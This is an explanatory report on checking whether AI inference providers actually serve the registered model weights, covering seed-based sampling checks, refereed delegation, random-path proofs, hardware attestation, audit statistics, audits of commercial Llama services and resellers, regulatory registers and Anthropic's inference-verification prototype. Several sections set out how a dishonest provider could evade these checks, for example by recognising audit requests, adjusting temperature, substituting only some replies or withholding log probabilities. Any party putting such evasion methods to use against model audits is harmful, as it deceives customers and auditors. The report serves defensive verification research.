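The checker expects "weekly". If the provider sent "daily", the gap is 0.3, and if it sent "never", the gap is 2.1. Rounding changes the scores slightly, so it can change which token ranks first when scores are close, but it is very unlikely to produce a large gap. The checker limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with results from trusted runs.

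The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. But a slightly altered model often matched on more than 95%, so the method needs many tokens to tell the two apart. With 300 tokens, it could distinguish 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly. Detecting a smaller change, in which the server stored its working memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

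The result also depends on which runs the checker accepts as honest. For the largest model, one widely used program differed from another by about as much as the 8-bit memory did. The researchers excluded that program from the main comparison, but a provider that used it in good faith might fail the check. With matching equipment, their standard measure detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 from a few thousand tokens. It could not do so reliably when they accepted runs on two types of graphics processor.

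A checker without the seed could still measure how probable the reply is under the registered model. The researchers defeated this test simply by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its replies had the right average probability. The test then did little better than guessing, while the method that uses the shared seed still worked.

A second method in *DiFR* compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. But it also can't show which model wrote the text, so *DiFR* recommends using both methods when the stakes are high.

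### Two providers and a referee

The hospital can avoid tolerances by sending its prompt to two providers that claim to run the same model. If their answers agree, it accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds the first step at which the two computations diverged and checks only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method, called *refereed delegation*, to AI models.

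For example, two providers start with 3 and have to double it, add 1, multiply by 3 and subtract 4.

| Step | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 6 | 6 |
| Add 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Multiply by 3 | 21 | 20 |
| Subtract 4 | 17 | 16 |

The referee sees that they agree on 7 but disagree on the next step. It multiplies 7 by 3, gets 21 and rejects B's answer without doing the other steps.

In a real model, the providers send digests of their intermediate results instead of the results themselves. The referee can find the disagreement by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty rounds for a million steps. Arun and colleagues send more digests at a time to save rounds. Once the referee has found the operation in dispute, there are three possibilities:

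- **The providers used different operations.** The referee knows the model's design and can see which operation belongs there.
- **They used different inputs.** If the input is a weight, the honest provider can show that it belongs to the registered commitment. If it came from an earlier step, the referee checks it against the result on which both agreed.
- **They got different results from the same inputs.** The referee repeats the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

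An honest provider always wins such a dispute, even against nine dishonest ones. In a majority vote, the nine would win if they agreed on a false answer.

But at least one provider must be honest. If both secretly run the same cheap model in the same way, their answers agree and the referee never gets involved. If they cheat in different ways, the referee rejects one wrong answer and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented computers in the same data centre. This favours open-weight models, since a company that keeps its weights secret is often the only one that can run them.

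The method also requires honest providers to produce bit-for-bit identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of additions on different graphics processors. On one 80-gigabyte processor, it nearly doubled the running time of an 8-billion-weight model, so two providers together use about four times the processor time of one ordinary run. They timed this software but not complete disputes between providers.

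They estimated that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task being proved. Solberg's system has since reduced the factor to between 41 and 90, so the advantage of refereed delegation is now perhaps ten- or twentyfold. It may be smaller in practice, because the reproducible software uses 32-bit numbers, while most services use 16 bits or fewer to run faster. The software also supports only one graphics processor per provider, which is too little for the largest models.

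### Opening random paths through the model

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, need only one provider and don't require the customer to have the weights. The provider commits to the whole computation but reveals only a small part of it:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which a register could hold.
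2. When the provider answers a prompt, it also commits to all the activations and sends this second commitment with the answer.
3. The hospital picks one output value at random, then one of the values that feed into it, and so on back to the prompt.
4. The provider reveals the values on this path, together with all the activations and weights that feed into each of them.
5. The hospital checks these against the two commitments and recomputes every value on the path.

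In the toy model, a provider that used a weight of 0.6 instead of the registered 0.5 would have committed to an output of 4.4. The hospital would see the registered weight, recompute the output as 4 and reject the answer.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking randomly chosen values, but found that two models often differ little in their early layers, so a random check there would probably pass even when the final answer was wrong. A complete path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

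They compared their method with zkLLM, the 2024 zero-knowledge system, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They timed both on the same computer but took zkLLM's proof size from its paper.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's work | 5.8 ms to commit, plus about 0.007 ms per opening | 388.3 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Checking time | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |

The provider's work is tens of thousands of times faster, but the guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues claim that the method detects a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's real activations, but not that it detects every false answer.

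The evidence for the narrower claim comes from comparing related models. The chat version of Llama-2-7B and its base model had measurably different activations on every path tested, though the test used only 25 texts. Two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels, also differed on all 176,100 paths.

The researchers then tried to forge activations that would fit the registered model. In one test, they searched about 3.5 million paths with an optimisation program. In another, they swapped the scores of the most and least probable tokens and tried to adjust the earlier activations to match. Neither attack reproduced the registered model's activations.

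These experiments are only indirect evidence that the check works. They measure how far the false activations are from those the registered model would have produced, but the hospital doesn't know what those would have been. It can only check whether each value on the path follows from the values that feed into it. Activations that fail one comparison will often, but not always, fail the other.

A more serious weakness is that a provider can cheat by altering a single value, which in a language model may be enough to change an important word. In a layer of 4,096 values, a random path has only one chance in 4,096 of passing through the altered one. To catch the change with 95% probability, the hospital would need about 12,270 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 42 GB, less any data the paths share.

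The hospital also has to choose the path after receiving the commitment. If the provider derived the path from a hash, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, it could keep trying slightly different commitments until the path missed the altered value. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version without this exchange to future work. For now, the provider has to keep the activations, or be able to reproduce them exactly, until the hospital has chosen the path.

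The method suits open-weight models best, because every check reveals some weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge, and Song's FlashProve-Next already places its random checks inside a proof intended to hide the weights.

### A signed statement from the chip

With *remote attestation*, the hospital relies on a secure processor to report which software and model a server has loaded, rather than checking the computation. This works for closed-weight models too, since the hospital sees only digests. The model can run in ordinary floating point, so the provider doesn't need a whole-number version.

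The processor contains a private key, and its maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights file and adds the digest to the processor's record. The hospital sends a new random number, and the processor signs it together with the recorded digests, so the provider can't reuse an old statement.

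The hospital checks the signature with the maker's certificate and looks up the digests of the weights and the serving program in the register. The digest of the weights is not enough by itself, because a program could hash the registered file and then answer prompts with another model. The register must also list the digest of a serving program that an auditor has inspected. The auditor would check that the program uses the file it hashes, doesn't quantise the weights without disclosure, and doesn't pass prompts to another server.

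The register and the server must also compute the weights' digest in the same way, since one model can have several digests.

So far, this covers only the loading link. To connect an answer to the attested server, the serving program can create a signing key inside the protected part of the processor and include the public key in the signed statement. It then signs each prompt and answer. Because the provider never has the signing key, it can't sign whatever it likes, as a dishonest provider could under Sharif's proposal for signed answers.

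The guarantee depends on the chip maker's design and keys, and someone with physical access to the machine, such as the provider, may be able to defeat the protection.

Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest attestation as one remedy for the "deployment integrity gap" in their audit of a bank. Attestation would work only if customers' software rejected answers from servers without a valid statement.

### How many replies escape a random audit

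Except for attestation, these methods are usually too expensive or inconvenient to apply to every reply. Suppose, as in the earlier example of sampled proofs, that an auditor checks 1% of replies at random, the provider substitutes another model for 10%, and a check always detects a substitution. On average, one reply in 1,000 is both substituted and checked. The chance of detecting no substitution in *n* replies is 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 2,995 replies.

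By then the auditor has checked about 30 replies, and the provider has sent about 300 from the wrong model. The table shows how these figures change.

| Replies checked | Replies substituted | Replies before detection is 95% likely | Substituted replies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 29,956 | About 300 |
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 | About 300 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | About 300 |
| 5% | 10% | 598 | About 60 |

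The last column depends almost entirely on how often the auditor checks. A provider that cheats less often avoids detection for longer, but can't send many more substituted replies in that time. The number of substituted replies is roughly 3 divided by the share of replies checked.

Random audits are therefore better at deterring a provider than at protecting an individual patient. If each substitution saves the provider one cent and has a 1% chance of detection, a fine of more than a dollar per detected substitution makes cheating unprofitable on average. *INTELLECT-2* describes a similar arrangement, in which contributors earn rewards for valid work and pay penalties for invalid work. They don't know which results a verifier will check, so they have a reason to do all the work properly.

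Real checks also make errors, and if a check detects only half of the substitutions, the auditor needs 5,990 replies instead of 2,995. DiFR's detection rate could easily be that low when the substitute is a lightly quantised copy and the replies are short. Pooling many replies gives the auditor more tokens, but if only a tenth of the replies are substituted, the genuine ones dilute the evidence.

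False alarms also add up over repeated checks. *DiFR* measured detection with 1% of honest batches wrongly flagged. At that rate, an honest provider would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 30 independent checks. Requiring two failures before accusing a provider would be safer, but the auditor would then need about 4,700 replies for 95% confidence and would still wrongly accuse an honest provider about 8% of the time.

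All these figures assume that the provider can't tell which replies the auditor will check. If it can always tell, it will use the registered model for those replies and the cheaper one for the rest, and no number of checks will expose it. If it recognises four in five checks, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The auditor then needs 14,978 replies, about 1,500 of which can come from the cheaper model.

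*DiFR* gives a realistic example in which an auditor checks a public service at temperature zero, where no shared seed is needed. Most customers use other temperatures, so a provider could run the registered model only for requests at zero. The provider might also recognise an auditor's account or a well-known test question and run the registered model for those requests. The check would still find honest mistakes.

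The auditor should therefore select from replies the provider has already sent to real customers. With DiFR, this requires the provider to use a known seed for ordinary requests too, but the reply itself then serves as the evidence. With TOPLOC, the provider must send the record of activations with every reply. Otherwise it could wait for the auditor's selection and run the registered model only on the selected texts.

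## What is observed in live services and official registers

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which model had written each answer, but in a live service only the company that runs it knows. In one audit, 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that differed measurably from those of the advertised model. The auditors couldn't tell whether the companies had swapped the models, quantised them or only used different settings.

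### An audit of 31 Llama services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for checking companies that host open-weight models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each at temperature 1. Both choose tokens at random, so their answers can differ even if the weights and settings are the same. But if they are the same, the service's answers should resemble the trusted copy's about as closely as they resemble each other.

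To measure resemblance, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the two collections, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

distance = average matches within the first collection + average matches within the second − 2 × average matches between them.

Suppose the prompt is "Take the tablet". The trusted copy returns "once a day" and "once a week", and the service returns "twice a day" both times. The trusted copy's two answers match each other at two word positions, and the service's two answers match at three. An answer from the trusted copy matches an answer from the service at 1.5 positions on average. The distance is therefore 2 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 2.

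To check whether luck could explain this, the auditor regroups the four answers into two new pairs and recalculates the distance. Of the three possible pairings, the original gives 2 and the other two give −1. The original would come out highest by luck a third of the time, so the auditor needs many more answers. With 250 from each side, the auditor can reshuffle them a thousand times and flag the service only if the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

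Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit inference, a difference few customers would mind. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test therefore complements weight fingerprints, which are meant to survive fine-tuning.

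In summer 2024, the researchers tested nine companies that offered up to four Llama models each. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit inference as honest. They ran each test ten times and flagged a service if it failed at least half the runs.

| Company | Services flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 |
| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 |

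Luck can't explain these results. Each test had a 1% chance of flagging an honest service, so 31 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average. Some of the differences were also large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A service that passed may still have run the wrong model. Most services return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the auditors had to compare characters, which made the test less sensitive. In trials, the character-based test always detected a model from another family, but it missed about a quarter of the most likely swaps, those between closely related models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

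One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication. The researchers released their program and a million answers, so others can check the analysis. The results are two years old and don't show how these companies serve models today.

Each test cost less than a dollar, so a hospital could afford to repeat it every month. The hospital could also test a closed-weight model if the auditor saved a few hundred answers during the spring audit and compared them with new answers in autumn. This would reveal a change since the audit, but not whether the provider had used the registered model for the audit.

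### Tests that miss quantised and mixed models

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could escape such tests. Their results are discouraging for anyone who sees only a service's text.

They first trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of copies quantised to 8 bits, using 10,000 training examples for each version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Other researchers had previously used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. Quantisation evidently leaves a model's style almost unchanged.

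Standard benchmarks are not much better at detecting a substituted model. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored 33.2% and the original 29.6%. Benchmarks can reveal a much weaker substitute, but a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a poor score on it. The provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the right model.

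Cai and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method on a provider that used a quantised model for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one.

A partial substitution is much harder to detect than a complete one. If a fifth of the answers come from another model, the average answer moves only a fifth of the way towards that model. The test measures squared distance, which falls to a twenty-fifth, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers. If 250 answers were enough to detect a complete substitution, detecting a 20% substitution would take about 6,250. That would cost only about $29 even on the most expensive service in the 2024 audit, but so many similar requests might attract the provider's attention.

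The two groups report different results for small models. Gao and colleagues detected most quantised copies, including those of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Using similar prompts, answer lengths and temperature, Cai and colleagues detected fewer than 20% of quantised small models, even when every answer came from the copy. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, passing the test is weak evidence that a small model is not quantised.

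The best software test uses *log probabilities*, which some services return with each token. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. An auditor who has the weights can calculate these values independently and compare them with the ones the service returned. The comparison can reveal differences that the text alone doesn't show, such as a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.64.

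This test also has practical limits. Log probabilities vary slightly with the processor and serving software, even for the right model, and an outsider can't calculate them for a closed-weight model. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, returned no log probabilities, and any other provider could stop returning them.

| Test | Detects a quantised copy? | How a provider can escape it |
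|---|---|---|
| Style classifier | No | Use a quantised copy |
| Standard exams | Rarely | Recognise the questions, or hide the temperature |
| Comparison of many answers | Sometimes | Substitute only a fifth of the answers |
| Log probabilities | Usually, if the auditor has the weights | Stop returning them |

### Resellers of closed models

Some customers buy access to closed-weight models from unofficial resellers, known as *shadow APIs*. The reseller is supposed to pass the customer's prompt to the official service, but it can keep more of the customer's money by sending the prompt to a cheaper model.

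*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited such resellers with LLMmap, the eight-prompt identification program. It then applied the test from Gao and colleagues to eight combinations of reseller and model, drawn from three of the resellers. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on both competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The LLMmap signatures of the models sold under these two names were also unusually far from the official ones.

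The agreement between the two methods matters because the second test alone would wrongly flag one honest service in twenty. The methods also use different prompts, so a fault in one set of prompts is unlikely to explain a difference that both find. The researchers warn that a pass does not certify that a reseller is honest, because it covers only the answers they collected.

An audit like this compares the reseller with OpenAI's official service, so it can show that the two differ, but not that OpenAI is running the model it registered. If OpenAI had replaced the model for everyone, an honest reseller's answers would still match those from the official service.

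*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also estimates which model a reseller is using and for what share of requests. The main experiments cover 16 models from ten families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with swaps within and between families. In a dispute, a customer could use the estimated share to claim a refund for that part of the bill.

However, the experiments count an alarm as false only if the service runs the right model with the same settings as the reference. The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't measure how often the test would flag a reseller that passed every prompt to the right model but added its own instructions. Added instructions may be as serious as a different model for the hospital, but the difference matters considerably to a court deciding whether the reseller sold a fake.

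### Why a mismatch does not prove deceit

A difference between two sets of answers shows that something in the service has changed, but not which term in Solberg's equation y = F(W, x, r). Gao and colleagues printed some of the answers behind Perplexity's failures. The prompt was a fragment of a reference to a book about horror films. The three answers from Meta's weights each continued it differently, naming different publishers or none, while all three from Perplexity began with the same publisher, city and year. A temperature lower than the one requested, or a fault in the program that chooses tokens, could produce this sort of repetition without any change to the weights.

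The hosts' serving software is another possible cause. Cai and colleagues ran two small open models themselves, always choosing the most probable token, and compared the models' answers with those from several services. Across 100 prompts, no answer matched exactly. They also warn that differences between serving programs can cause false alarms in the test from Gao and colleagues, even with a reputable host.

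Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the test more sensitive both to a provider that substitutes a fifth of its answers and to a harmless difference in rounding. With enough answers, almost any two programs would look different. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference matters, preferably by measuring the distances between several honest installations of the same model.

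A company may also have told its customers about the change, in which case it would not mislead them. At the time of the 2024 audit, two of the nine companies had disclosed methods that could affect answers. Fireworks reused stored replies to similar requests, and Together used quantisation. Together still passed every test, while the companies with the most failures had disclosed no such methods. The test results are therefore a poor guide to whether a company has disclosed its changes.

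A difference does not always make the answers worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the change in accuracy, with the distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in that change. In several cases, both versions failed most of the problems, but in different ways.

An auditor could build a stronger case by testing for a specific substitute. If a service sold as Llama 70B differs from the 70B model and closely matches the 8B model, its settings are unlikely to explain the difference. Even then, an engineer might have entered the wrong model name by accident. To establish deceit, an investigator would need the company's internal records or evidence that it treated audit requests differently from other requests.

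### What the EU and Chinese registers record

The two best-known official registration schemes, in the European Union and China, don't require providers to enter anything that would identify a model's weights. An auditor who suspects a substitution therefore can't count on finding the approved weights in either register.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to register most high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, in an EU database. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems. Under Annex VIII, the information a provider must enter includes the provider's name, the system's trade name and purpose, a brief description of its data and logic, whether it is still on the market, and a copy of the declaration that it complies with the Act. The provider must also enter any reference that helps to identify and trace the system. This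 could be a digest, but the Act doesn't require one, and a product number would probably be enough.

Providers must keep their entries up to date, but they need a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", a change that they did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A provider could therefore fine-tune or quantise a model without a new assessment if the change was planned, or if it affected neither compliance nor purpose. This is reasonable as a rule about risk, since reassessing every small update would be wasteful, but it means that two different sets of weights can share one valid entry.

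China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms cover services that can influence public opinion. Within ten working days of starting such a service, the provider must file its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. The provider must update this information within ten working days of any change. Rules from 2023 extend the filing procedure to generative AI services with similar influence and add a security assessment. The list in the 2022 rules doesn't include a digest, and a provider could replace a model's weights without changing the filed name, field or type of algorithm.

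Official thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model leave a similar gap. Under the AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings further duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared such thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference. They help regulators decide which models to examine, but not check which model customers are served afterwards.

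A required digest would fill part of this gap at little cost, though the hospital would also need evidence from the running service.

### Signing, blockchains and secure hardware in use

Providers of open-weight models can publish signed digests without a change in the law, and IBM already does so for some of its Granite models. But in April 2025, Red Hat described integration with Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as a future possibility. It said the signing project was at an early stage and was not part of its supported products.

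*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) argues for urgent action because attackers are already exploiting the way people share open models. It also gives the most reasonable opposing view, that other problems are more pressing, the tools are still changing too quickly, and workable solutions would cost too much. The cost objection is weak for signing, because a provider only needs to hash its files and sign one list. The objection about changing tools was stronger in 2025. If the signature format changed every few months, customers would have to keep updating their checking programs, and many would probably stop checking.

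The evidence for blockchain registries is weaker. Park and colleagues ran their ownership registry only on a test network, so their work doesn't show that any provider would pay to use it or that any customer would consult it.

Ansari also examined what large vendors offer for closed-weight models, using documents dated 22 May 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and a less detailed survey of Amazon Bedrock. The study rates twenty ways of governing inference, four of which directly concern whether an answer came from the right model.

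| Evidence | What the four vendors offered | Ansari's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation of inference | Google rents out secure machines, but doesn't use them to attest Gemini's answers | 2 to 3 years away |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Nothing | 5 to 10 years away |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Nothing | 5 to 10 years away |
| Signed reasoning or tool requests | Anthropic and Google | In use |

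The signatures in the last row protect the vendor from altered input, but they don't let the hospital verify which weights produced the final answer. Claude can return its intermediate reasoning in a signed block. If the customer sends the block back with the next request, Anthropic's service uses the signature to check that Claude produced the block and that nobody has altered it. Google does the same for Gemini and, with one version, rejects requests that lack a required signature.

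Ansari attributes the lack of remote attestation to vendors' product decisions, because the hardware is already on sale. An experiment by Cai and colleagues supports this for small models. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 with and without the processor's security features. With 64 simultaneous requests, the features reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3% and increased the wait for the first token by about 16%, differences most customers would hardly notice.

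*AViD Workshop 2026* describes current secure hardware as usually impractical for models whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Such a model has to run on many processors, and the single-processor experiment doesn't show how much the security features would slow the traffic between them. A hospital that uses a small open model could reasonably ask its host for attestation now, but a customer of the largest closed models may have to wait for it.

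The finding that no vendor offered zero-knowledge proofs is straightforward, but the estimate of five to ten years looks too pessimistic. Ansari based it on the claim that proofs take orders of magnitude too much computation for commercial use. That is still true of proving every reply, but Sable and FlashProve have since shown that one graphics processor can prove answers from large models in minutes, which is fast enough for occasional checks. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed with Ansari on five.

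The finding also covers only those four vendors and leaves out start-ups such as Attestable. According to noze, Attestable launched on 11 August, after the date of Ansari's documents. Its claims about small proofs remain unverified.

### Anthropic's provable-inference commitment

Among the four vendors, Anthropic has made the most specific public commitment. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a published list of safety and security goals, included a prototype of "provable inference". According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic described this as a way of signing a model's outputs so that they are "attributable to a specific set of model weights". The prototype was one of two ambitious security projects that Anthropic selected by April 2026. In the May version of the roadmap, the two projects have target dates of 15 and 30 September.

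On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the goal with a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company also began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. These signatures had already revealed one fault, which Anthropic called extremely rare and harmless.

The prototype works with the systems that serve real customers, so it is more than a laboratory demonstration. But the report is Anthropic's own, and the company doesn't explain in its public roadmap how the prototype checks the weights, how many answers it covers or how often it makes mistakes. Anthropic leaves some details out of the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Outsiders can't judge from the report whether the prototype would detect a deliberate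 substitution by someone inside the company.

Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification". It explained that its aim had always been strong assurance that nobody had tampered with the stream of tokens, and that several methods besides formal proofs could provide this. The change makes sense for Anthropic's own security, because signatures take far less computation than proofs and can expose an intruder who alters tokens between servers.

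A customer wants evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. If Anthropic holds the signing keys and runs the checks itself, it can detect tampering by others but can't prove its own honesty to the customer. FlashProve, which Anthropic published two weeks later, produces proofs that outsiders can check, but Claude's answers still come without them.
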